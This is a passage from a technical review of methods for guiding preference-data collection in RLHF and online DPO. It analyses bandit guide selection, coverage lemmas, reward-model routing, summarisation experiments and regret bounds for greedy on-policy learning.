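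Since the win rates are unknown at the start, choosing among the policies is a bandit problem, with each policy as an arm. The algorithm uses an upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each guide's observed win rate. In the standard form, with $\hat p_w$ for the win rate of guide $w$ after $n_w$ trials, the score is

$$\hat p_w + \frac{c\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n_w}}.$$

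Huang and colleagues set the constant $c\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ to 1, which makes the bonus $1/\sqrt{n_w}$. The learned policy gets no bonus and scores 0.5, because a policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with itself. If no guide scores above 0.5, the algorithm selects the learned policy, and both responses come from it. Data collection then becomes unguided, without a switching time set in advance.

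A guide that wins 44% of its comparisons has a score of 0.44 + 0.10, or 0.54, after 100 trials, so the algorithm keeps using it. After 400 trials the score would be 0.44 + 0.05, or 0.49, which is below the threshold of 0.5. It crosses that threshold at about 278 trials. In general, a guide with a win rate $p$ below one half lasts for about $1/(0.5-p)^2$ trials, which is 25 trials at 30% and 10,000 at 49%. The rule rejects clearly bad guides quickly and uses most of its trials on guides that do little harm. Raising the threshold to 0.55, as in the researchers' experiments, would remove the 44% guide after 83 trials.

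The rule can also drop a good guide because of bad luck. A guide that would win 55% of the time in the long run loses its first five comparisons about 2% of the time, which leaves it with a score of 0.45. The algorithm then stops selecting it. Some bandit rules slowly raise the bonus of an unused arm so that it gets another trial, but a constant of 1 doesn't do this.

### Updating the opponent

A guide's win rate is measured against one version of the learned policy, so old trials become misleading after an update. Suppose a guide won 60% of 400 comparisons with an earlier version but wins only 44% against the current one. If the developer pools all the trials, they will keep using the guide for about 1,370 more comparisons. If they restart the count after the update, they will stop using it after 278.

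Starting afresh gives every guide another chance, but the algorithm must use more labels to test them all again. Four guides that each win 44% of the time would use about 1,100 labels after every update. The rule is therefore a poor match for updates as frequent as those of Asghari and colleagues, who updated after every 64 prompts. With 64 labels spread evenly over four guides, each guide would have 16 trials and a bonus of 0.25, so the rule could drop only guides that won less than a quarter of the time.

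### Where win rate and value disagree

The earlier example with three responses shows how a win rate can favour the wrong guide. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the table identifies each guide by the scores it gives them. The learned policy starts as the reference policy, with a value gap of 0.27. The half-trained policy, which would be optimal if the true rewards were half as large, has a gap of 0.08.

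| Guide | Value gap | Coverage coefficient | Win rate against reference policy | Against half-trained policy | Against optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.08 | 1.24 | 57% | 51% | 45% |
| (1, 2, 0) | 0.27 | 1.94 | 59% | 53% | 46% |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.22 | 2.24 | 54% | 48% | 42% |

All three win rates fall below 50% as the learned policy improves, so the rule would eventually drop every guide. But the guide with scores (1, 2, 0) has the highest win rate at every stage, despite having the largest value gap. Its policy produces B 72% of the time, and B usually beats C, the reference policy's most common response. The win rate doesn't include the KL penalty for producing B so often.

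This guide is no better than the learned policy by value even at the start, but it is still ahead by win rate when the learned policy's gap has shrunk to 0.08. The rule would therefore keep this guide too long, and would slightly favor it over the guide with much better coverage. Distinguishing the two guides' win rates would take thousands of trials, so in practice each guide would probably collect a substantial share of the data.

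Best-of-N selection changes what the rule tests, because both responses then come from the learned policy. A win rate above 50% means the guide can still pick better-than-average responses from the current model, even if a policy trained on the guide's scores would be much worse. A guide that picks at random wins 50% of the time, and its bonus keeps it above a threshold of 0.5 until an unlucky run of labels pulls it below. Following such a guide does no harm, since a random choice among samples is just another sample, but it wastes the extra generations.

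### Lemma 5.1 and its direction

Huang and colleagues connect win rates to coverage through Lemma 5.1. Let $P(\pi \succ \bar\pi)$ be the win rate of a collecting policy $\pi$ against a comparison policy $\bar\pi$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi) \ge \max_{\gamma>0,\,\bar\pi}\left(\sqrt{\big(\gamma+2P(\pi\succ\bar\pi)\big)\log\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}}+\sqrt{\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\bar\pi)}{2\beta}}\right)^{-1}.$$

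The number $\gamma$ has no meaning of its own, and taking the maximum over it gives the strongest bound. The lemma gives a lower bound on the coverage coefficient. A larger coefficient means worse coverage, so the lemma can show that a guide has poor coverage but cannot show that it has good coverage.

The proof starts from the overlap between the two policies, $\sum_y\sqrt{\pi(y|x)\,\bar\pi(y|x)}$, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they share no responses. If they often produced the same responses, each would win a fair share of the comparisons, so a very low win rate means little overlap. If the comparison policy is also close to optimal, $\pi$ must overlap little with the optimal policy, and the coverage coefficient of $\pi$ must be large. The second square root accounts for the comparison policy's value gap. The argument assumes only that people prefer the response with the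 higher reward at least half the time, which is weaker than assuming the full Bradley–Terry model.

The published proof drops a factor of one half at one step, but the result still holds when the comparison policy is the optimal policy, as in the informal version on Huang and colleagues' poster. By Jensen's inequality, the coverage coefficient is at least 1 divided by the square of the overlap, which is a stronger bound than the lemma requires.

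The table gives the lemma's minimum when the comparison policy is optimal.

| Win rate against the optimal policy | Coverage coefficient is at least |
|---|---|
| 25% or more | 1 |
| 10% | 1.18 |
| 5% | 1.48 |
| 1% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 7.3 |

Every coverage coefficient is at least 1, so the lemma gives no information about a guide that wins at least a quarter of its comparisons. It is also weak when the reward range is small. With a range of 2, even the worst response beats the best 12% of the time, and the lemma's minimum can't exceed 1.13. If the comparison policy's value gap is $2\beta$ or more, the second square root is at least 1 and the bound is useless at any win rate.

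Lemma 5.1 supports rejecting guides that almost always lose to a near-optimal policy, but it doesn't support a cutoff at 50%. That cutoff is based on the simpler idea of following an expert until the learner surpasses it, which makes the learned policy the natural opponent. Huang and colleagues choose the learned policy because it should approach the optimal policy during training. Early in training, though, a guide can easily beat the learned policy without having good coverage.

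### When winning too often is a warning

In Remark G.4, Huang and colleagues note that a very high win rate can also be a sign of poor coverage. The overlap argument applies here too, because a policy that almost always beats a near-optimal opponent must produce different responses from it. Such a policy may win by moving very far from the reference policy, and the win rate doesn't include the KL penalty for doing so.

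Best-of-N selection can cause this even with a perfect reward model. In the three-response example, suppose the model picks the best of 32 samples from the reference policy. The selected response is A about 97% of the time, and C only about once in 13 million. The selected responses beat the optimal policy's 69% of the time. But because of the KL penalty, the optimal policy still produces C 28% of the time, so the coverage coefficient of the selected responses is about 970,000. The reversed version of Lemma 5.1 can't be used to detect the problem, because it is informative only when the win rate is above 75%.

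Algorithm 3 favours guides with exceptionally high win rates anyway. Huang and colleagues argue that such guides probably cover the high-reward responses well and can help in practical training, though they acknowledge that favouring them departs from their theory. The example partly supports their argument, because the neglected response is the worst one. The other response in each pair also helps. If the learned policy is still the reference policy, half of all the collected responses come from it, and the coefficient for the whole collection is 1.34, compared with 1.78 without the guide.

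This defence is less convincing when an imperfect guide wins by repeatedly picking one good kind of response. The learned policy's half of the data keeps the other kinds from disappearing, but it can't make them common if the policy rarely produces them.

### Bandits that choose the labeller

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) also uses a bandit, but to choose which reward model labels the training data. The bandit picks one reward model for each batch of prompts. The language model generates 30 responses to each prompt, and the chosen reward model's scores are used to form preference pairs for DPO training. The bandit, LinUCB, takes the prompts into account, so it can learn to use one reward model for mathematics and another for creative writing. Huang and colleagues keep one win rate per guide across all prompts and leave finer selection to future work.

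After each batch, the bandit's payoff is the negative of the training loss, so it measures how easily the language model learns the reward model's labels and uses no human judgement. The loss is low when the language model clearly separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Nguyen and colleagues take a low loss as a sign that the reward model's rankings were consistent and informative. But a reward model that always prefers longer responses is also consistent, and the language model could learn its preference easily.

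The main experiments used four reward models, each with seven billion parameters, to train Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. The table shows average accuracy on three tests covering commonsense reasoning, school mathematics and general knowledge.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human-written answers | 71.8% |
| Average of all four reward models' scores | 73.7% |
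| Random reward model for each batch | 74.7% |
| Single reward model with the best benchmark score | 74.9% |
| Pairs on which the reward models agree most | 75.4% |
| LASeR | 76.3% |

Most of the gain over fine-tuning came from preference training of any kind, and the bandit scored 1.6 points higher than random selection. Its advantage was larger on real chatbot prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, LASeR had a win rate of 73% against score averaging and 56% against the best single reward model. LASeR also trained about twice as fast as score averaging, because it ran only one reward model per batch.

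Nguyen and colleagues also tested LASeR without training the language model, using the chosen reward model to pick the best of several answers about long documents. On questions about a single document, LASeR had an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, of 37.5, compared with 35.1 for the best single reward model. On summarisation, the two were almost equal.

LASeR never switches to unguided collection with human labels, because every arm is a reward model. If the language model improves beyond what any of them can usefully judge, the bandit can only switch to another one. The bandit's payoff wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the language model can fit a reward model's mistakes as easily as its correct judgements. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that performance may suffer if every reward model in the pool is weak or biased.

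Adding human labelling as another arm wouldn't be enough. When two responses differ in reward by 1, people pick the worse one 27% of the time, so even a perfect model of their preferences has an average loss of 0.58 per label. If a reward model always labels a given pair the same way, the loss on its labels can approach zero. A bandit that minimizes loss would therefore tend to choose the reward model over human labelling. Algorithm 3 avoids this problem because people judge every arm, and the unguided arm has a known score of 0.5.

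In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2026) found that LinUCB often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. They suspect that it had too few observations of each model and that the batches looked too similar. They also criticise LASeR for using one reward model for a whole batch and for starting with no knowledge of the models' strengths. Their method first learns from existing preference datasets which reward model is likely to judge a given pair correctly. During training it uses Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible performance estimate for each model and picks the model with the highest, so it still occasionally tries models with poor early records. The method outperformed LASeR, but reward models still supply all the new labels.

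## What the summarisation experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested Algorithm 3 on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary. They trained T5-small, an early Google language model with 80 million parameters (60 million according to one of their posters). They scored its summaries with a reward model distilled from Llama-3-8B and released with *RLHF Workflow*, rather than with human judges, and treated those scores as the true reward.

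The experiments tested four guides. ROUGE-Lsum and BERTScore compared each new summary with the human expert's summary in the dataset. The other two were larger language models, T5-base (250 million parameters) and T5-large (770 million), which scored a summary by its log-probability. T5-large was the best guide and ROUGE-Lsum the worst, even though ROUGE-Lsum used the expert's summary and T5-large didn't.

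### From 36 summaries to one training pair

Training ran for three rounds of 10,000 articles each. For each article, the learned policy wrote 36 summaries. The bandit chose a guide to rank 32 of them, and the guide's top four were pooled with the four unranked summaries. The simulated judge then scored all eight. The highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became the chosen and rejected responses in the training pair.

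A guide won an article if the best of the eight summaries was among its four picks. Picking at random would win half the time. Huang and colleagues required a win rate of 0.55 because they believed a stricter threshold would improve performance. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ added to the win rate after $n$ articles, a guide that picks no better than chance drops out after about 400 articles, while one that wins 54% of the time lasts for about 10,000, which is a whole round.

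This procedure requires more work from the judge than the single comparison in Algorithm 3. Finding both the best and the worst of eight takes ten pairwise comparisons, so 30,000 articles would need 300,000. A person could probably do it faster by reading eight short sentences and marking two, but that would be harder with long answers. Whether or not a guide is used, best-against-worst pairs also have the wide margins and low connectivity that Pukdee and colleagues described.

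### The results

Huang and colleagues compared the full method with three simpler ones: training without a guide, always using ROUGE-Lsum, and always using T5-large. After each round, both policies being compared generated one summary for each of 10,000 test articles, and the researchers used the same reward model to pick the better summary. The table gives the full method's win rates, averaged over three training runs, with 95% intervals.

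| Training method and round | Against no guide | Against always ROUGE-Lsum | Against always T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, round 1 | 52.1 ± 1.2% | 53.1 ± 1.1% | 49.5 ± 0.9% |
| DPO, round 2 | 53.3 ± 1.6% | 54.5 ± 1.3% | 49.1 ± 0.4% |
| DPO, round 3 | 54.0 ± 1.2% | 53.3 ± 1.5% | 50.6 ± 0.3% |
| IPO, round 1 | 52.3 ± 1.0% | 50.4 ± 1.6% | 49.9 ± 0.4% |
| IPO, round 2 | 55.2 ± 1.4% | 52.3 ± 0.3% | 50.1 ± 0.3% |
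| IPO, round 3 | 55.3 ± 1.1% | 51.8 ± 0.5% | 50.3 ± 0.5% |
| XPO, round 1 | 52.3 ± 1.1% | 53.4 ± 0.8% | 50.2 ± 0.3% |
| XPO, round 2 | 51.6 ± 1.3% | 54.7 ± 1.6% | 49.1 ± 1.3% |
| XPO, round 3 | 52.2 ± 1.6% | 53.8 ± 2.9% | 49.2 ± 1.1% |

IPO is related to DPO but trains towards a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses instead of widening the gap without limit. The XPO runs kept XPO's exploration bonus but drew both responses from the learned policy, whereas in the original theory one response comes from an exploring policy and the other from a fixed policy.

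### A modest gain over no guide

All nine intervals in the "no guide" column lie above 50%, so guidance probably helped, but the gain is small. A win rate of 54% means 5,400 wins and 4,600 losses on the test articles. If the differences in score follow a bell curve, their average is about a tenth of their standard deviation.

The intervals may also be too narrow. The correct multiplier is 1.96 for estimates from many runs, but 4.30 for estimates from three. If Huang and colleagues used 1.96, the corrected interval for DPO in round three would be ±2.6 points, which still excludes 50%. The interval for XPO would be ±3.5 points, so its gain of 2.2 points could be due to chance.

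The experiment doesn't show how many labels the guides saved, because every run used the same number of articles. Measuring the saving would require continuing the unguided run until it matched the quality of the guided ones. Asghari and colleagues compared online and offline training in this way. When a model is improving slowly, a small difference in quality can correspond to a large difference in label count, so the saving here could be large or small.

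The evaluation also measures only reward, without the KL penalty. A guide tends to improve the chosen response and so widen its margin over the rejected one. This could push the policy further from the reference policy, and some of the extra wins may come from that drift.

### Choosing a guide and dropping it

Huang and colleagues conclude that their method quickly adapts to the best guide without getting stuck with a bad one, and that it returns to ordinary online learning when the guides stop helping. The evidence that it chooses well among guides is better than the evidence that dropping them improves the final policy.

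The full method started with no information about which guide was best, yet it roughly matched a policy trained with T5-large from the start, with an average win rate of 49.8% across nine comparisons. Testing the other guides therefore barely reduced performance, as the size of the bonus would suggest. If the best guide wins 65% of the time and another wins 60%, the bandit stops choosing the weaker one after only about 400 articles.

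Always using ROUGE-Lsum was worse than the full method in all nine comparisons, though one interval includes 50%. Whether ROUGE-Lsum was worse than having no guide is less clear. The third-round results allow a rough indirect estimate, if the Bradley–Terry formula also holds for win rates between policies:

| Training method | Always T5-large against no guide | Always ROUGE-Lsum against no guide |
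|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.4% | 50.7% |
| IPO | 55.0% | 53.5% |
| XPO | 53.0% | 48.4% |

These estimates could easily be off by two points. They suggest that the worst guide did little harm with DPO or XPO and may have helped with IPO. They also suggest that T5-large accounts for nearly all of the full method's gain, so a developer who had happened to pick it as the guide and used it throughout would have done about as well.

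Huang and colleagues report that the bandit changed its choices as intended, relying on the high-quality guides early on and moving to unguided collection as the learned policy improved over the three rounds. If the switch had clearly improved learning, the full method should have pulled ahead of the T5-large policy by round three.

With DPO, the full method's win rate rose from 49.1% in round two to 50.6% in round three, a final lead of only 0.6 points. Chance variation over 30,000 test comparisons would by itself give an interval of about ±0.6, twice as wide as the reported ±0.3. With IPO the lead was 0.3 points, within its interval, and with XPO the full method finished slightly behind, at 49.2%.

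Three rounds may be too few to see the benefit, since a switch that happens mainly in the last round has little time to affect the policy. It would be useful to compare this with following T5-large for two rounds and then dropping it regardless of win rates. That would separate the benefit of switching from the benefit of using win rates to time the switch.

### What overtaking means when a guide only re-ranks

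All 36 summaries came from the learned policy, so these experiments did not compare it with a separate guide policy. The win rate measured whether the four summaries the guide picked were better than four random samples from the same model.

The bandit therefore drops a guide when its ranking no longer helps enough. A simple model can estimate how much help is enough, assuming that the guide's scores and the true rewards are both normally distributed across the summaries of one article. The last column gives the number of unguided summaries needed to get an equally good best response.

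| Correlation between guide's scores and true reward | Guide's win rate | Equivalent number of unguided summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8 |
| 0.08 | 55% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 67% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 19 |

A guide can pass the 55% threshold with a correlation of only 0.08. At that level, it helps about as much as showing the judge one more summary, but requires generating 28 more. A guide with a correlation of 0.3 is more useful. The best of eight summaries that include its picks is as good as the best of 13 random ones.

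The correlation that matters is among the learned policy's current samples, and it can change during training even though the guide stays fixed. Suppose a guide rewards fluent writing but not accuracy. Early in training, some samples are clumsy, so the guide's ranking removes many bad ones. Later, nearly every sample reads well and the remaining differences are in accuracy, so the ranking is close to random. The bandit then stops using the guide, even if the guide is a language model that still writes better summaries than the learned policy.

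Conversely, a crude rule that only detects misspelled names could help guide data collection for as long as the policy misspells names, even though training a policy to maximise the rule's score would produce a useless summariser.

Keeping a guide too long also does less harm under re-ranking than the theory predicts for a fixed guide policy. Once the ranking is uninformative, re-ranking mainly wastes computation. It would do serious harm only if the guide consistently picked worse-than-average summaries or kept excluding a valuable kind. The tiny difference between dropping T5-large and keeping it is therefore about what one would expect, and it is weak evidence about how much harm a fixed guide policy would do.

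### Why the larger models' own summaries worked less well

Re-ranking worked better than using summaries written by T5-base and T5-large, even though the second approach was closer to the theory. Huang and colleagues suspect that the larger models' text was too improbable under the learned policy.

This fits how DPO learns. Raising the probability of a sentence the policy would almost never write may require large changes to the model, and these can make its other responses worse. Favouring one of the policy's own better sentences requires a smaller change. The explanation is plausible, but a direct test would vary how improbable the guide's text is while keeping its quality the same.

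The finding is useful for a developer who has a strong language model, because the obvious approach is to copy the model's answers into the training data. It also means the version of the method closest to the theory was less successful.

### A simulated judge with perfect consistency

The simulated judge always prefers the summary with the higher score, but people sometimes choose the worse one. Such mistakes would pull every guide's measured win rate towards 50%, so a guide just above the threshold with clean labels might fall below it with human labels. The mistakes would also weaken the training signal in both guided and unguided runs.

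The same reward model supplied the training labels and scored the final policies. This is a fair test of how well a policy learned the preferences in those labels, but it can't show whether readers would prefer the guided summaries or whether the policy learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. People could have checked a few hundred of the final summaries at modest cost.

ROUGE-Lsum and BERTScore required a human-written summary for every training article. A developer with 30,000 such summaries could train on them directly, which weakens the experiment as evidence that text-similarity metrics are practical guides. The main result is less affected because the best guide used only the article and the candidate summary.

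### The cost of sampling and the size of the model

Guided collection required generating 36 summaries per article, compared with eight without a guide. Over a full run with guidance throughout, that is 1.08 million summaries instead of 240,000, plus 960,000 scores from the guides. If each human label costs a dollar or more, as Lambert estimates, generating 28 extra one-sentence summaries with a small model adds little to the total cost. For long answers from a large model, the extra generation could cost more than the labels it saves.

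T5-small was tiny even when the experiments were run. The judge was about a hundred times larger, and the best guide about ten times larger. A developer training a leading model has no guide ten times that model's size, and may have to use one smaller than the model itself. A smaller guide could still rank answers usefully, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one, but the T5 experiments don't test this. Huang and colleagues cite limited resources and leave much larger models to future work.

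A related study, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), used larger and more recent models but a different way of steering data collection. It compared active and random selection of training data in online DPO, using three models with about two to three billion parameters. Each result is an average over three runs of 625 training steps. On a harmlessness task with the reward model Beaver-7B as judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 60.5% with active selection and 60.2% with random selection. For Llama-3.2-3B, the win rates were 87.5% and 86.3%. Both differences are far smaller than the variation between runs.

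A few differences were much larger. With another judge, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 96.5% with active selection and 73.7% with random selection, but the random runs had a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Two runs near 96% and one near 29% would produce those figures. Three runs are too few to tell whether active selection prevented a failed run or was just luckier. The T5 runs varied far less, but their largest gain over no guide was only about five points.

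## Learning without a guide

A guide is useful only if learning with it takes fewer labels than ordinary online learning. Online learning already improves its own data, because each update moves the policy towards responses people prefer and the next batch of pairs contains more of them. If this happens quickly, a guide can help only briefly.

### Why fresh samples help even without new labels

In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues proved that offline DPO works reliably only if the reference policy covers every possible response, however bad. Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. DPO learns from pairs of the first two and slightly underestimates both rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, underestimating each by 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability to the third response, which nobody has judged. The KL penalty is then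 infinite, because the reference policy gives that response zero probability.

Ordinary RLHF guards against this by measuring the KL penalty on new responses that the policy generates during training, so the penalty immediately reflects any drift towards unseen responses. If the reward model's scores are bounded, the policy stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, and the data only have to cover policies within that limit.

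A reward model fitted to the offline data scores these new responses, so they need no new human labels. Song and colleagues also got part of the benefit without a reward model by adding a KL penalty, measured on fresh samples, to DPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. A fair test of a guide should give the unguided policy the same advantage.

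### The coverage improvement principle

Song and colleagues treated coverage as a fixed property of the reference policy. Kim and colleagues studied how coverage changes when people label responses from the latest policy in every round. Their coverage improvement principle is that, with a large enough batch, each update produces a policy that collects better data for the next update.

In their main setting, a policy has one adjustable weight for each feature of a response, and the learner's error is the distance between its weights and the optimal ones. The coverage cost $C$ compares how much the responses vary. If the optimal policy's responses vary 100 times as much as the collected ones along some combination of features, the cost is at least 100. Let $C(r)$ be the highest cost of any policy within distance $r$ of the optimal one. One round of DPO on $n$ labels then brings the error down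 to about

$$r_{\text{next}} = \sqrt{\frac{A\,C(r)}{n}},$$

where $A$ collects the factors that don't depend on $r$. A smaller error lowers the coverage cost, which lowers the next error further.

Suppose that $C(r) = e^r$, that the starting distance is 10, and that the batch is just large enough to halve the error in the first round. If we treat the formula as exact, four equal batches give:

| Batch | Error before | Coverage cost of the collecting policy | Error after |
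|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22,000 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 148 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 1.04 | 0.034 |

The first batch only halves the error, but it removes more than 99% of the penalty for poor coverage. By the fourth batch, coverage is nearly perfect and the only remaining error comes from label noise. Larger batches would reduce that error.

### Offline and on-policy label counts

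An offline learner pays the initial coverage cost on every label. By the lower bound that Kim and colleagues proved, it needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the initial cost. On-policy DPO needs about

$$C\log\frac{D}{\varepsilon} + \frac{D^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $D$ is the starting distance. The first term pays the coverage cost once per round for a small number of rounds. The second is the price of precision and doesn't involve coverage.

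With $D = 10$ and $C = 22{,}000$, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million labels offline. On-policy, it takes 22,000 × 4.6 + 10,000, or about 111,000. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes 220 million labels offline and about 1.2 million on-policy. These counts omit constants and further logarithmic factors, so they illustrate the scaling but can't be used to plan how many labels to collect.

The comparison assumes that the optimal policy is among the candidates, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that rewards span a limited range, and that $\beta$ is about $1/D$. A weak penalty therefore implies a large distance $D$, and the coverage term $C$ may be enormous because it can grow exponentially with $D$.

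### The minimum batch size

On-policy learning still starts with a batch in which every response comes from the starting model. The guarantee requires each batch to contain at least about $C$ labels. With fewer, the first update may not bring the model any closer to the optimal policy, and improvement may never begin. Kim and colleagues cite earlier results that, in the worst case, any learner starting from the reference policy, online or offline, needs roughly this many samples. If a good response appears once in 22,000 samples, people will probably have to judge thousands of pairs before they see one.

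The constants in the theorem make the formal threshold far higher. With ten features, rewards scaled so that $\beta D = 1$, and a target of halving the error each round, the required batch is more than a million times $C$, before a logarithmic factor. Real training evidently works with much less, since Asghari and colleagues updated their policy after every 64 prompts. The theorem explains why the first batch is hard, but developers can't use it to choose the size of that batch.

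Batches can differ in size. The number of labels needed to cut the error by a given proportion grows with $C(r)/r^2$. If $C(r) = e^r$, this ratio is 220 at a distance of 10, 1.8 at a distance of 2, and 110 at a distance of 0.1. Kim and colleagues conclude that a run may benefit from more labels early, when coverage is poor, and late, when the aim is precision. If coverage improves fast enough, batches can shrink each round until a large final one, and the total number of labels is about the size of the first and last batches combined.

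### A design with two rounds

Kim and colleagues also found a way to avoid needing extra data when initial coverage is poor, without knowing which responses are good. They draw half of each batch from the learned policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses that the developer chooses before training. The fixed set follows a G-optimal design, a statistical method that picks measurements to minimize the largest uncertainty in any prediction.

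For each prompt, the construction first finds a set of responses whose features differ in as many directions as possible. It then chooses how often to use each prompt. In the first round, labels on these responses make the learner's estimate reasonably accurate in every direction, so the resulting policy has good coverage. The second round collects responses from that policy and refines the estimate in the directions that matter for the optimal policy.

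Each round takes about $dD^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, where $d$ is the number of features, $D$ is the starting distance and $\varepsilon$ is the target error. The error is measured along the directions in which the optimal policy's responses vary. With ten features, a starting distance of 20 and a target error of 0.1, each round takes about 400,000 labels. The coverage coefficient could be $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

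It isn't obvious how to build this set for a language model, because doing so requires known features, a calculation for every prompt, and access to every possible response, including strange ones that no model would write. Kim and colleagues' language-model experiments tested on-policy training, not this design. But the result suggests that a developer without a good guide could still improve the first batch by making it more varied.

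### Experiments with on-policy DPO

Kim and colleagues first compared on-policy and offline DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters and a larger reward model as the judge. The on-policy run generated and labelled new pairs in each of five rounds. The offline run made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five repetitions, the on-policy model kept improving, while the offline one levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

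They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length. The starting model scored 32.0%, and offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes. On-policy DPO scored 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its three rounds. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed.

The summarisation experiment gave both runs the same amount of training, but the on-policy run received five times as many labels. A test of label efficiency would give the offline run the same number of labels on fresh responses from the starting model. Still, the simple loop kept improving without a guide or an exploration bonus, which makes it a strong baseline.

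Penalising departures from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference policy can undo this. REBEL, an earlier method that trains directly on reward differences, uses that penalty. If each round reaches its exact solution, $K$ rounds have the same effect as dividing the penalty strength $\beta$ by $K$, so the policy eventually gives only the highest-scoring response. Developers who periodically reset the reference policy therefore need a stronger penalty at each stage. In the chat experiment, REBEL rose to 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five. A corrected version that subtracts the reward already learned reached 44.1%.

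### Why greedy sampling can be enough

Kim and colleagues' learner works in batches, while *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* analyses one that updates after every label. This learner fits a reward function to all the labels so far, computes the best policy for that reward, and samples one response from that policy and another from the reference policy. Its regret grows only like $\log T$, even though it adds no bonus for uncertain responses.

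The KL penalty makes this possible. The value gap of a policy trained on an estimated reward $\hat r$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big],$$

where the average is over a policy between the learned and optimal ones. After $t$ labels, the squared error is proportional to about $1/t$. Adding $1/t$ over 10,000 rounds gives about 10. Huang and colleagues' bound for guided learning rests on an offline guarantee that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, and adding that over the same rounds gives about 200.

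The penalty also ensures that every response can appear in the data. When rewards are between 0 and 1 and two policies are each optimal for some reward function, the probabilities they assign to a response differ by a factor of at most $e^{2/\beta}$. The regret bound includes this factor, which becomes very large when $\beta$ is small.

The original bound also includes the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep encountering responses whose rewards it can't predict from its earlier data. This dimension can be very large for flexible models. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes it by averaging over all the earlier policies, each of which covers the current one to within that same factor, but the resulting bound has an extra $\log T$.

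*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of penalties beyond KL and to preferences that form cycles. It assumes that the available responses cover the relevant features well, and its bound grows with the fourth power of the number of features.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table gives the main dependence of each regret bound when rewards lie between 0 and 1. It leaves out numerical constants and the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions or policies. The symbol $d_E$ denotes the eluder dimension.

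| Method | Regret after $T$ rounds | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, original analysis | $\frac{1}{\beta}e^{2/\beta}\,d_E\log T$ | Weak penalty or large eluder dimension |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues | $\frac{1}{\beta}e^{2/\beta}(\log T)^2$ | Weak penalty |
| Exploration bonus | The smaller of $d_E/\beta$ and $\sqrt{d_E T}$, times logarithms | Large eluder dimension, heavy computation |
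| TPO, late in a run | $\sqrt T$ | Applies only after a possibly very long wait |

All four analyses assume that the true reward or optimal policy is among the candidates and that the learner can solve its fitting problem exactly. The greedy learner and TPO also both compare each response with one from the reference policy, which yields little information when one response nearly always wins. The greedy bounds avoid the most extreme cases by limiting rewards to a range of 1, so no response beats another more than 73% of the time.

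The logarithmic bounds are far better than the square-root one for long runs, but the constants matter more for runs of realistic length. The factor $\frac{1}{\beta}e^{2/\beta}$ is 109 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 5 billion when $\beta = 0.1$. TPO has nearly the same exponential in the constant of Lemma 3.1, so in practice it would not reach its late stage when $\beta = 0.1$. Neither guarantee is useful at that value, and Kim and colleagues note that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

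A lower bound shows that part of this problem is unavoidable. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a learner choosing among $K$ unrelated options. Its regret must grow at least like $\frac{K}{\beta}\log T$ when the penalty is strong enough, and like about $\sqrt{KT}$ when the penalty is weak. With 100 options and $\beta = 0.1$, the logarithmic expression becomes smaller only after about 2 million rounds. A weakly penalised learner may therefore show no sign of the logarithmic rate over a few thousand labels.

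Wang and colleagues saw a similar change in a small simulation with three prompts, three responses and 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than sampling with an exploration bonus when the penalty was strong or moderate. As the penalty weakened, the greedy policy concentrated on inferior responses, and sampling with the bonus eventually had lower regret. In the simulations in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, which used $\beta = 1$, the regret of greedy sampling was slightly higher than that of the optimistic methods but grew at a similar rate.

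The square-root result is an upper bound, and a sharper analysis might give TPO a logarithmic one too, so these comparisons don't prove that guided learning is slower. But Huang and colleagues' late-stage result holds even with no guides, and a simpler learner now has a bound that grows more slowly, so the theory doesn't justify keeping a guide late in a run.

### When only the best response counts

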